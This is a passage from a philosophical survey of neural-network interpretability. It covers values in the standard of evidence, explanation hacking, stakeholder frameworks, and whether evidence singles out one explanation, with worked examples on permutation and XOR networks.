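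In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that good results don't free pragmatists from questions about internal structure. Success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. Pragmatists reply that they already look for such failures. The DeepMind team tells researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own proxies and to replace any that no longer reflect progress toward the goal. It also accepts correctly predicting the effect of an intervention as a proxy task.

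With that concession the two positions are fairly close, but Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state in advance which rival explanations the evidence could rule out, a step the programme leaves optional. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that measures of usefulness need the same safeguards as other measures, including a comparison with a randomised network, because a method can appear useful by chance.

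An explanation may also stop being useful when conditions change. In the invented example, someone might choose explanation A when 10 per cent of the queries are about interventions, but its error would rise from 4.8 to 24.4 per cent if that share grew to 80 per cent. Joshi and colleagues list real cases, including edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when a user rephrases the question and steering vectors that become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. They think such failures matter little in exploratory work but a great deal when safety depends on the method.

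Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a general result of this kind. Suppose that predictions from an explanation are almost as good as those from the true model, with average errors that differ by at most ε. But suppose there is a region of inputs where the explanation does worse by at least δ on average. If a share λ of the inputs now comes from that region and the rest are as before, the explanation's error exceeds the true model's by at least

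λδ − ε.

If, for illustration, δ is 0.5, ε is 0.01 and λ is 0.2, the gap is at least 0.09, which is nine times the largest gap possible before the change.

Realists can't simply use this result against pragmatists, because a compressed account of the true mechanism also leaves things out and may fail on some inputs. But they can say that knowing the mechanism helps people find those inputs. For example, the earlier rule says that the XOR network answers yes when at least one bit is 1. Someone who has seen the "both" unit knows which input will break this rule, while someone who has only checked the rule on other inputs does not.

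The tests of sparse autoencoders complicate this argument, since the supposedly more meaningful features performed worse on unfamiliar prompts than the plain probe. A pragmatist will conclude that only testing shows what carries over to new conditions. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders' training did not determine which features ought to carry over, so the failure was predictable. Both readings fit the results so far. Joshi and colleagues' reading would gain support if someone used their theory to correctly predict which features survive a change of conditions.

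It also matters whose purpose an explanation serves. As Li notes, American law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In another invented case, a lender rejects an applicant who would have got the loan if she had earned 3,000 dollars more, or if she had lived in a different district. The lender mentions only her income, because mentioning the district might suggest discrimination. She receives advice she can act on, but not the fact she would need for a complaint.

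Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this sort of selection "explanation hacking". They criticize the trend towards recourse explanations, which tell people what to change to get a different decision, and argue that explanations of automated decisions should aim at understanding instead. The provider of a recourse explanation chooses which of many possible changes to mention, even though the explanation seems to serve the person who receives it. A lender may even have a choice of models. Li trained several accurate models on the same simulated credit scores, and a standard attribution method ranked late payments above credit use in some and below it in others.

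Requiring explanations to be true doesn't solve the problem, since everything the lender told the applicant was true. The stand-in framework helps a little more. The lender's answer looks adequate if μ contains only queries about income, but a single query about the district reveals what is missing. However, under this framework, whoever gives the explanation chooses μ and only has to disclose it, which is of little use to an applicant who receives one sentence in a letter. Pragmatists who want to exclude explanation hacking therefore need a rule about who chooses the queries. They might give the choice to a regulator or to the applicant, but they would have to defend that rule on moral grounds, because measuring an explanation's error can't show whose questions it ought to answer.

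## Whether moral and social values may set the standard of evidence

Pragmatists may need a moral rule to decide whose questions an explanation should answer. It is more controversial whether moral and social aims should also affect how researchers judge the answers. Defenders of the value-free ideal say they should not.

The value-free ideal is narrower than its name suggests. Almost everyone accepts that moral and social aims influence what scientists study, and that ethics limits how they study it. Neuroscientists, for example, don't damage people's brains to find out what a region does, however much they would learn. Almost everyone also accepts that scientists need some values, such as accuracy, to draw general conclusions from limited data. Sterkenburg reports in *Values in Machine Learning* that the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, following Heather Douglas, therefore prefers the name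 "epistemic-values-only-in-scientific-inference ideal".

Suppose a team that wants to prevent harm studies how a chatbot refuses harmful requests. Defenders of the value-free ideal don't object to that motive. They and their critics disagree about whether the team, once it has its test results, may consider the harm a mistake would do when deciding if the evidence is sufficient.

### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

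In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, that scientists cannot avoid this influence. His argument has four premises:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one might be wrong.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
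4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is partly an ethical matter.

Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgements as scientists, not only as citizens who decide what to do with the results. He noted that people want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

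Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 by rejecting the first premise. One hypothesis usually bears on many decisions, and a mistake does more harm in some than in others, so there is no single answer to how bad it would be to accept the hypothesis wrongly. For example, a textbook might include the team's explanation of how the chatbot refuses harmful requests, or a company might rely on it when dismissing its human reviewers. On the view usually credited to Jeffrey, the team should report how probable the explanation is and let the textbook's author and the company decide whether it is probable enough. Sterkenburg points out that Jeffrey himself was less confident in this view. Jeffrey's main point was that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, and he saw "great difficulties" in the view this seemed to lead to.

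Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted another hypothesis, namely that the probability is 0.9. Taken literally, this argument is not convincing, because people can be fairly sure that it will rain without accepting any hypothesis about how sure they are.

A practical version of the rejoinder is harder to answer. Researchers have to settle what the data are before they can calculate a probability. In an example Douglas gave in 2000, from research on the toxic chemical dioxin, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed cancer. Counting a doubtful slide as a tumour raises the risk of a false alarm, and not counting it raises the risk of missing a real danger. Before the team studying the chatbot can report 0.9, it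 has to make similar decisions about which answers count as refusals, which prompts to include and what to put in place of the parts it ablates, and in doing so it accepts many smaller claims.

Gregor Betz, who defends the value-free ideal, recommends that scientists state their uncertainties and hedge each conclusion until it is beyond reasonable doubt. To do this, the team could repeat its analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and report a range, such as 0.7 to 0.95. This is good advice where feasible, but ten choices with two options each require 1,024 analyses, and the company may have no use for a wide range. The researchers will therefore still have to make some choices themselves.

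It doesn't follow that researchers should use moral values to make those choices, because they could choose the more probable classification each time. Opponents answer that this policy treats a missed danger and a false alarm as equally bad, which is itself a value judgement. As a compromise, the philosopher Stephen John has suggested that scientists keep to fixed, high standards of evidence when they address the public, so that people with different values can all rely on what they say. Someone would still have to choose the standard, but researchers wouldn't adjust it from case to case.

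To separate legitimate influences from illegitimate ones, Douglas's *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) distinguished a direct role for values, in which a value is itself the reason for a choice, from an indirect role, in which it only helps decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. A direct role is proper when someone picks a topic or rules out a cruel experiment. It is improper when someone decides what to believe, because a company's wish for its chatbot to be safe is no evidence that it is safe. But Douglas thinks the harm a mistake would do to people is a legitimate reason to demand more evidence.

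### A threshold set by the costs of error

Decision theory gives the indirect role a precise form. Let p be the probability that an explanation is true. Let C₁ be the cost of accepting it if it is false and C₂ the cost of rejecting it if it is true, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting the explanation then has an expected cost of (1 − p)C₁, and rejecting it has an expected cost of pC₂. Accepting is cheaper when

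(1 − p)C₁ < pC₂.

Adding pC₁ to both sides gives C₁ < p(C₁ + C₂), so one should accept the explanation when

p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂).

If accepting a false explanation is as bad as rejecting a true one, an explanation should be accepted when its probability of being true is above 0.5. That threshold rises to 0.99 if accepting a false explanation is 99 times as bad.

Suppose the textbook's author and the company both give the explanation of the chatbot a probability of 0.9. The author might regard including a false explanation and leaving out a true one as equally bad, and so include it. The company would reject it if letting harmful requests through were 99 times as bad as paying reviewers it doesn't need.

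Rudner's supporters can cite this result because it gives no threshold until someone specifies how bad each error would be. Jeffrey's supporters can cite it too, because p and the severity of the errors enter the formula separately, so one group of people can supply p and another can judge the severity.

Following the formula can also mean accepting a claim that is probably false. Suppose there is some evidence that one part of a network leaks private data, and switching that part off would do little harm. If C₁ is 1 and C₂ is 4, the threshold is 0.2, so an engineer should switch the part off even if the probability of a leak is only 0.3. This is a sensible precaution, but it would be absurd for the engineer to believe that the part leaks data. Defenders of the ideal conclude that the formula applies to actions and that belief should depend on the evidence alone. Their opponents can accept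 this and reply that publishing a claim is also an action with consequences.

People can often postpone the decision instead. Suppose each mistake counts as a loss of 10, and further tests that would settle the matter count as a loss of 2. Accepting then has the lowest expected loss when p is above 0.8, rejecting when p is below 0.2, and testing when p is in between. Further testing makes mistakes less likely but does not remove values from the decision, because someone has to judge how much harm a delay would do.

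### Linking a model to the world

Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, assumes that some argument like Rudner's succeeds and asks what follows for machine learning. She focuses mainly on what people can learn about the world from an opaque model and how they explain decisions based on it. She argues that non-epistemic values partly determine how much the opacity matters when researchers link the model to the phenomenon being studied, construct explanations, and judge whether someone understands.

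The obstacle at the first stage is the link uncertainty described earlier. Sullivan's example is the pneumonia model mentioned in connection with Zerilli. Medical researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could keep those patients and let the others recover at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. But the researchers' data came from patients treated in hospital, so to draw conclusions about care at home they assumed that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home.

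A second model, trained on the same data, used readable rules. According to one of them, patients with asthma had a very low risk of death. Their risk was low because hospitals put them straight into intensive care. Suppose that 10 per cent of all the pneumonia patients die, but only 5 per cent of those with asthma die because they receive intensive care, and 25 per cent of them would die if sent home. A model trained on the hospital's records can learn the 5 per cent figure but not the 25, so it will recommend sending home some of the people who most need to stay.

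As far as Sullivan knows, nobody used explanation methods on the neural network itself to check whether it had learned the same rule. The researchers inferred that it probably had, and they did not put the network into practice. She thinks the possible harm made the network too risky to use and also raised the standard of evidence for accepting that it explained anything about the risks of pneumonia.

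The case supports the first claim better than the second. The assumption about care at home was factually false for patients with asthma, whatever anyone thought about the value of a life, so a defender of the value-free ideal would also have rejected the network as a guide to those patients' risks. The possible harm did give the researchers a good reason to look for the mistake.

A better test of Sullivan's second claim would keep the evidence the same and change only the consequences of error. Suppose researchers correct the data and find that a new account of the risk factors has a probability of 0.9. A hospital manager estimating next winter's demand for beds might need a probability of only 0.5 to rely on it, while a doctor deciding whom to send home needs 0.99. Rudner would say that the account is acceptable for the manager's purpose but not for the doctor's. Jeffrey would say that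 both need to be told the same probability, 0.9, and that the researchers have no reason to declare the account acceptable or unacceptable.

### A postcode in a parole decision and in a cancer screening

Sullivan's discussion of constructing explanations begins with purposes that don't require truth. An online shop may tell customers that it recommends a product because other buyers chose it. If the shop only wants customers to buy more, the best explanation is the one that sells most, whether or not anyone can see how the recommendation system works. The explanation has to be at least approximately true if the shop wants customers to understand the system.

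She argues that moral values matter even when the purpose is understanding, and compares two risk models. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts have used in sentencing and parole decisions, and critics have accused it of racial bias and of using people's postcodes. HRisk+ is a hypothetical model of her own that doctors use to choose patients for medical trials or extra cancer screening. Both models are opaque, are kept secret by the companies that own them, and use postcodes. In her example, living in a certain area raises the risk of arrest because of how the police work there, and the risk of cancer because of an old toxic waste site.

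A doctor can tell a patient, "You need more screening because people in your area have higher rates of this cancer." But a judge who refused parole because people in the prisoner's area reoffend more often would not have given an adequate explanation. The prisoner could fairly object that the decision should depend on what he himself would do. Sullivan similarly argues that a doctor may reasonably base a treatment on what worked for a patient's identical twin, but a judge may not base a sentence on what the defendant's twin did.

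Part of this contrast is about evidence. In her example, the waste site affects cancer, which is what the doctor wants to predict. The policing affects arrests, but the judge wants to predict crimes. The postcode is therefore a worse guide for the judge, even without any moral argument. The example of the twins is better because it removes this difference in evidence. Even if a twin's behaviour predicted the defendant's very accurately, it would be unfair to punish one for what the other did.

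The judge, however, owes the prisoner a justification. Even if people from the area do reoffend more often, the evidence for this is good, and it is why the judge refused parole, the refusal could still be unjust. Sullivan grants that a judge might legitimately use the postcode as evidence, but thinks the explanation must also connect the statistics to the particular person and to norms of fairness. This shows that moral values help determine what an explanation for a prisoner must include, but not that they affect how much evidence the judge needs for each statement in it.

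The contrast also affects how much people need to know about the two models. In the United States, judges may not base sentences on race, so a prisoner has a strong interest in knowing whether the model uses postcode as a proxy for race. In medicine, some people argue that race helps to predict certain diseases, though others dispute this. The company that makes the sentencing model might therefore have to reveal more than the company that makes the medical one, even if the models are equally complex.

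### When someone counts as understanding

Sullivan measures understanding by how many questions of the form "what if things had been different?" a person can answer, and suggests that more answers are necessary when more is at stake. Knowing that faulty wiring caused a house fire may be enough for a neighbour but not for the official investigating it. An explanation like "users like you also read this" might be enough for a recommended news article, but not for a recommended doctor.

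The stakes can also be personal. In Sullivan's example, Zoe and Thijs are looking for flats on the same website, which recommends listings because "users like you" chose them. Thijs has at least six months to find a flat and belongs to no group that such systems tend to disadvantage. Zoe has to move soon and knows that some systems filter by race or nationality. Sullivan concludes that Zoe needs to know more than Thijs about what "like you" means before she understands her recommendations.

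Zoe has reason to ask more questions. But suppose that she and Thijs can each answer the same four questions about the website, and that this is enough for Thijs. On Sullivan's view, if Thijs's landlord then tells him to leave by Friday, he might stop understanding his recommendations without forgetting anything. Sullivan is applying pragmatic encroachment, the view that the stakes affect whether someone knows something, and its critics object to consequences like this one. It seems simpler to say that Zoe and Thijs understand the website equally well and that Zoe needs to understand it better.

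### Whether precision depends on morals or only on purposes

The same question arises for explanations of networks themselves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that how precise an explanation must be, and how to measure its precision, depend on the interpreter's aims. They add that people apply mechanistic interpretability to safety, ethics and governance, and that these uses strongly influence how much evidence researchers demand. In this respect, they think the field is more like climate science or public health than theoretical physics.

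This argument involves two standards that are easy to confuse. Precision is how closely an explanation must match the network. Confidence is how sure researchers must be that it matches that closely. Suppose they test an explanation on randomly chosen inputs and it never fails. The table gives the number of tests they need to rule out a given failure rate. "95% confidence" means that an explanation failing at that rate or more often would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test.

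| Failure rate to rule out | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument about aims mostly concerns the rows, while Rudner's concerns the columns. A defender of the value-free ideal can leave the rows to an engineer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also observe that uses influence the choice of column in practice, but that alone doesn't show that they should.

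A researcher who is curious about a circuit and one who wants to make the network run faster may need different levels of precision without disagreeing about ethics. Moral values matter when the purpose doesn't settle which users the explanation must be accurate for. For example, an explanation might correctly predict a chatbot's behaviour on 99 per cent of all prompts, but on only 60 per cent of those in one dialect, which make up 2 per cent of the total. It would meet a requirement of 98 per cent accuracy on average, but not one of 98 per cent for every group of users. Two engineers who both want to monitor the chatbot could disagree about which requirement to use because they disagree about what the company owes to people who speak the dialect.

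So Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right that a measure of precision can express a moral choice, and so can the choice of query distribution in the stand-in framework. But the figures of 99 and 60 per cent are the same whichever requirement the engineers prefer.

### Reasons that concern only accuracy

Some philosophers make the stronger claim that values affect even the step from data to conclusion. Sterkenburg examines Johnson's version. Data never determine a general conclusion, so every learning algorithm needs further assumptions or criteria, such as simplicity. Johnson argues, drawing on Longino, that nobody can cleanly separate the epistemic criteria from the social ones. Her example is a sleeping drug that regulators approved after trials that ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism. Treating the male body as standard was simpler, but it led women to take doses that were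 too high.

Sterkenburg thinks this argument is too hasty, because the extra assumptions can be beliefs about the subject. For example, someone who sees that one sample of a salt has a certain crystal form may conclude that all samples of that salt have it, because they believe that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form. The belief might be false, but it is about crystals, and they use it to get the right answer.

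He also finds epistemic reasons in the general methods of machine learning. One basic method is to choose, from a set of candidate classifiers, the one that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. If the set isn't too rich and the examples all come independently from the same source, a theorem guarantees that, given enough examples, the chosen classifier will probably be almost as accurate on new cases as the best one in the set. Accuracy alone is therefore a reason to restrict the set, and simplicity matters here as a condition of the guarantee rather than as a separate value.

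Ravit Dotan has drawn the opposite conclusion from other theorems, which show that every learning method does badly in some possible situations. She argues that accuracy can't select a hypothesis without further assumptions, so moral and social values are natural candidates to help select one. Sterkenburg answers that assumptions about the particular subject can do this, and that people choose these assumptions for the sake of accuracy. He also argues that if sceptics are right that nothing ultimately justifies reasoning from past to future cases, moral values don't justify it either.

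Sterkenburg still does not defend value-free algorithms. He discusses a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They chose their measure of error because it suited their training procedure. That reason is practical rather than epistemic, but it is hardly moral, and the same is true of many non-epistemic reasons he identifies, such as saving computation or making the mathematics easier. Their choice of data, however, can matter morally. The digits came from post that passed through Buffalo, New York, and the network misread some styles of handwriting that were missing from the training examples. If a post office used such a network, letters from people who write in those styles would be more likely to go astray.

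Sterkenburg limits his analysis to the design of the learning algorithm. He thinks the argument from inductive risk applies naturally to the later decision that a trained model is good enough to use. Accepting an explanation of a network resembles that later decision. His analysis therefore helps show that a researcher can choose a method such as a sparse autoencoder for epistemic reasons, but it gives little support to the value-free ideal against Rudner's attack, which concerned the decision to accept a hypothesis.

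Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, use a similar strategy on a choice that many philosophers consider unavoidably moral, the trade-off between an accurate model and one that people can interpret. They argue that researchers can sometimes settle it without moral values, in one of two ways:

- **Nobody has to choose.** The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin found that three rules using only age and the number of past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.
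- **One aim clearly matters more.** AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins, and biologists can check its predictions by experiment. Since nobody is close to understanding how proteins fold, Grote and Buchholz think researchers should for now simply choose the most accurate model.

Their claim is only about some cases, and these two support it. Another of their examples, a network for classifying lesions in breast scans, is less convincing. The network compares parts of each image with typical examples, so doctors can follow how it reaches a classification, and it is nearly as accurate as the best opaque models. If it misses a few more cancers than they do, someone still has to decide whether the doctors' better understanding is worth the difference. That decision might be purely epistemic if the doctors and the network together make fewer mistakes than the opaque model would, but otherwise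 it involves weighing harm to patients.

### The worry about wishful conclusions

Defenders of the value-free ideal fear that people who let values influence how they assess evidence will believe what they want to believe. The best-known example is Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories of heredity became official doctrine in the Soviet Union partly because they suited its politics. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a similar reason to welcome an explanation that implies the model is safe.

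Sterkenburg uses Zina Ward's distinction between motivating and justifying reasons. A motivating reason is why someone does something, while a justifying reason supports doing it. In her example, a politician who owns a nursing home votes to expand healthcare benefits for the elderly. His motive is profit, but the expansion may still be justified because it reduces inequality. Likewise, an employee who hopes to find that a model is safe may still produce sound evidence that it is. Readers should judge the evidence itself, though the employee's motive gives them good reason to check it more carefully.

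Douglas's rule that values may play only an indirect role should prevent wishful conclusions, because it forbids treating a wish as evidence. But the threshold formula shows how someone could follow the rule and still reach a wishful conclusion. The company might count lost sales as the cost of rejecting a true explanation and give little weight to the harm users would suffer if the explanation were false. With C₁ at 10 and C₂ at 90, the threshold is only 0.1. The company can then accept the explanation it wanted on very weak evidence, having used its values only to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate.

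The value-free ideal doesn't fully solve this problem, since a company could also reach the conclusion it wants by choosing easy tests and calling the choice technical. Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher who defends a role for values in science, proposed in 2004 that values become illegitimate when they drive an inquiry towards a predetermined conclusion. Researchers explaining networks could apply her criterion by stating, before they see any results, the threshold, how they weighed the consequences of error in setting it, and what result would make them reject the explanation. This would stop the company from changing how it weighs those consequences after a disappointing result, though its original weighing could still be unfair.

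### Disclosure and its limits

If researchers can't keep values out, they can at least disclose the uncertainties, as Betz recommends, or the values that guided their choices, or the likely effects of those choices on things people care about. Disclosure works only if researchers can put this information into words and their readers can understand it.

Disclosing the values behind a choice works best when the researchers made the choice knowingly. Suppose a company wants software that identifies good job applicants and defines a good employee as one with high sales. Anyone who asks the designers why will learn that they preferred a measure that is easy to count, and that the software ignores how well people work with their colleagues.

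Disclosing motives works less well when the designers did not foresee the effects of their choices. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The designers had used the cost of a patient's past care as a measure of need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs. The designers could have disclosed every motive, such as a wish to use plentiful data, without revealing this error. Obermeyer's team found it by comparing the software's scores with the patients' actual health.

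Sometimes a flaw doesn't come from any choice the designers made. A network trained to classify skin lesions learned to associate rulers with cancer, because doctors had more often placed a ruler beside malignant lesions in the training photographs. Nobody's values led to this error, so patients could not have learned of it from a statement of values. Explanations of networks can fail in the same way. If an automated search finds a circuit that scores well only because of an accident in the prompts, researchers have to test the explanation on other prompts to discover this, however honestly they state their aims.

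### Involving the people affected

Another approach is to give more people a say in the standard. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, proposes a framework for judging explanations of automated decisions. "Reasons" are the explanations themselves, which may cite the features of the case or the design of the system, including the training data, the mathematics and the choice of what to measure. "Values" are the ethical and social assumptions behind each of these. "Stakeholders" include developers, users and people affected by a decision, as well as ethicists, social scientists and policymakers, whom earlier lists left out.

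Kasirzadeh's main example is Nora, an invented job applicant whom an algorithm rejects. Nora might learn which of her features lowered her score. But she might also ask why the company trained the algorithm on those particular past employees, or why the algorithm has no way to represent the hardships she has overcome. An explanation of the trained model alone wouldn't answer these questions, but Kasirzadeh's framework includes them. She thinks some cases need far less explanation, such as a program that sorts pictures of dogs by breed for fun.

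Kasirzadeh also argues that an explanation can be true and still not good. On this view, if the algorithm rejected Nora because she is a woman, and the law forbids using gender, she should not accept the explanation. This confuses justification with cause. Nora should reject her gender as a justification for the decision, but she should want to know that it was the cause, because she needs that fact for a complaint. If people treated the explanation as inadequate because the decision was unjust, they would discard the best evidence of the injustice.

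Stakeholders have a stronger claim to help weigh the harms of error, because they suffer those harms. Suppose a chatbot's developers think wrongly accepting a safety explanation is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, so their threshold for accepting one is a probability of 0.5. The users think wrongly accepting it is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, so their threshold is 0.9. An explanation with a probability of 0.8 will satisfy the developers but not the users. Kasirzadeh's framework would bring both groups into the discussion, but it has no rule for deciding between them. If the researchers report the 0.8 separately from anyone's judgment of the harms, both groups can at least see that they disagree about the harms and not about the network.

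## Whether the evidence singles out one explanation

Evidence sometimes can't separate an explanation from its rivals, although a researcher who gives the explanation a probability of 0.8 assumes that it can. If a scale shows only the combined weight of two boxes, no number of weighings will reveal what each box weighs. Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would determine its unknown quantities uniquely, given the model's assumptions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to explanations of neural networks, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence under fixed standards.

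Having several explanations is often harmless. They may answer different questions about a network or describe it at different levels, as the earlier explanations of the XOR network did. Two networks may also solve the same task in different ways, and so have different explanations. Explanations conflict only when they give different mechanisms for the same network while answering the same question, by the same standards and at the same level of detail. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

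### Two accounts of networks that multiply permutations

One such conflict concerns permutations, which are rearrangements of a list. Multiplying two permutations means carrying out one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks with one hidden layer to name the product of any two permutations, and reported finding the algorithm the networks had learned. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up and reported a different algorithm.

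The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues describe represents each permutation by a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the product. It has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for the two inputs, a and b.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix for the product, ab.
3. For each possible answer c, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c, and add up the numbers on the diagonal. The sum is largest when c is the right answer.

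With the simplest matrices, the diagonal sum counts the items that end up where they began. The sum is 5 if c is right, because undoing c then returns all five items to their places, and at most 3 if c is wrong.

Chughtai and colleagues had several kinds of evidence. Two patterns of diagonal sums accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. The input weights looked like a lookup table of matrices, and they could extract the matrix of the product from the hidden units. Ablating what the algorithm treats as noise did not harm the network's performance.

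Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. On their account, hidden units check where single items go. As a simplified example, suppose the network must determine whether doing permutation a and then permutation b sends item 1 to place 5. This happens if a sends item 1 to the place whose contents b moves to place 5. A hidden unit can add a number that depends on where a sends item 1 to a number that depends on which place b moves to place 5. In one of their examples, these numbers run from 4 to −4 in steps of 2, and they cancel only when the two places match. The hidden unit replaces negative sums with 0, so the network needs another unit with the signs reversed to detect the remaining mismatches. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of an item with a place, identify the product of a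 and b. Mathematicians call the set of permutations that send a given item to a given place a coset.

To test this, Stander and colleagues intervened on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one of the two numbers reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100 per cent. They also replaced the rule that turns negative sums into 0 with one that drops the minus sign, and the networks' already tiny error became several million times smaller. This makes sense if all that matters is whether a sum is zero, and Stander and colleagues saw no reason to expect it if the networks used the matrix algorithm.

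They could also explain why the output scores had seemed to support the matrix algorithm. A network that checks items one by one in effect counts how many items ab and c send to the same place. With the simplest matrices, this count equals the diagonal sum, so the output scores could not distinguish the two accounts.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then trained another 100 networks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, they concluded that both teams had found real properties of the hidden units but had not explained how the units work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not said how the hidden layer multiplies matrices. The coset account did not rule out the possibility that the numbers also nearly cancel for the wrong pairs, which would make the network unreliable.

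In the new account, the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors. For five items, these can be five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. The network has at least one hidden unit for each pair of vectors. A hidden unit's input weights fit this description if and only if they have both properties that the earlier teams reported. The account also solves a puzzle from the first paper by explaining why networks learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. The common kind needs only 25 hidden units, and the rare kind needs 100.

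Wu and colleagues tested the accounts with compact proofs. A program used each explanation to calculate a minimum accuracy without running the network on all 14,400 pairs of inputs. The new account guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every pair. The coset account gave no guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues caution that a failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, because whoever translates the explanation into a program may do it badly. They claim to understand only about half of the networks. Many of the others visibly depart from their account, for example by lacking some of the pairs it describes.

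They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account cannot fit, and the results went in the same direction as in the original experiments. The original results are therefore not strong evidence for the coset account, although the interventions could have refuted it.

This dispute gave Ayonrinde and Jaburi a reason to rank explanations by their virtues. But ranking the two explanations would not have been enough to settle it, because both were incomplete. Finding structure that both teams had missed was what helped. The dispute therefore leaves open whether complete explanations can conflict. To find out, researchers need a network small enough that they can list every candidate explanation.

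### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute XOR, each with two hidden layers of three units. They then searched for explanations in two ways, which correspond to how researchers study larger networks:

- **Where, then what.** They ran every possible circuit by itself, with the rest of the network removed, and kept those that made no mistakes. They then looked for a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to describe each unit in the circuit. A gate is consistent if some cut-off separates the unit's activity into the gate's 0s and 1s.
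- **What, then where.** They started from a logical formula for XOR and looked for units that could play the part of each step. A location passes if patching those units always changes the output as the formula predicts.

They report two XOR networks in detail. For the first, they tried only two formulas by hand. For the second, they tried all 56 formulas up to a certain depth.

| | First network | Second network |
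| --- | --- | --- |
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 | 59 |
| Consistent interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Formulas tried | 2 | 56 |
| Formulas that pass | 2 | 4 |
| Locations for those formulas | 159 | 12 |

The first network had about 536 interpretations per circuit. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one location. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates.

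Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't list every circuit in it, but they found 3,209 valid ones in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

### How one network can pass for two algorithms

One set of activations can support two readings, as in this invented network. Unit P counts the ones in the input. Unit Q doubles the count, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with 0. The output is 3P − 2Q, and a value above one half counts as a yes.

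| Number of ones | P | Q | Output | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | no |

With a cut-off of 0.5 for P and 2 for Q, P detects "at least one" and Q detects "both", and the network outputs yes when P is on and Q is off. With a cut-off of 1.5 for P and 0.5 for Q, P detects "both" and Q detects "at least one", and the network outputs yes when Q is on and P is off. Each reading gives the correct output for every input and matches the activity of both units, but the two readings give each unit a different role.

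The same exchange occurs in a circuit from the second network. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of this circuit. In half of them, one unit has a low cut-off and means "not both", and in the other half it has a higher cut-off and means "neither".

Patching distinguishes the two readings in the invented example. If we run the network on an input with a single one but give P the value it has for two ones, P is 2 and Q is 1, so the output is 4 and the network answers yes. The first reading predicts this answer, because P still indicates "at least one" and Q still doesn't indicate "both". The second reading predicts no, because P indicates "both". The first reading also correctly predicts the result of every other patch of this kind.

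The second search already required formulas to pass such patches, and four still did. However, the four differ less than their number suggests. One is "at least one bit is 1, and not both". Another is "it is false that both bits are 1 or neither is". These two use the same units and differ only in how they label them: a unit that stands for "at least one" in the first stands for "neither" in the second, with 0 and 1 exchanged. The other two formulas repeat a step that the network doesn't need to repeat to compute XOR.

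The disagreement about location is harder to dismiss, because in the second network either of two units can serve as "at least one", and each formula allows both choices. These results show that current tests are too weak to single out one explanation, but the totals don't measure how many substantially different mechanisms remain. The count of circuits can include the same working circuit several times with different idle connections, because a circuit passes if it is enough to compute XOR, even if some of its connections do nothing.

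### Redundant parts

Two parts of a network may also do the same job. Suppose someone adds an exact copy of the "both" unit to the original XOR network and connects it to the output with the same weight, −2. On the input 1, 1, the output is now 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, so the answer is still no. Ablating either copy alone raises the output to 0, and the answer remains no. Ablating both raises the output to 2, which changes the answer to yes.

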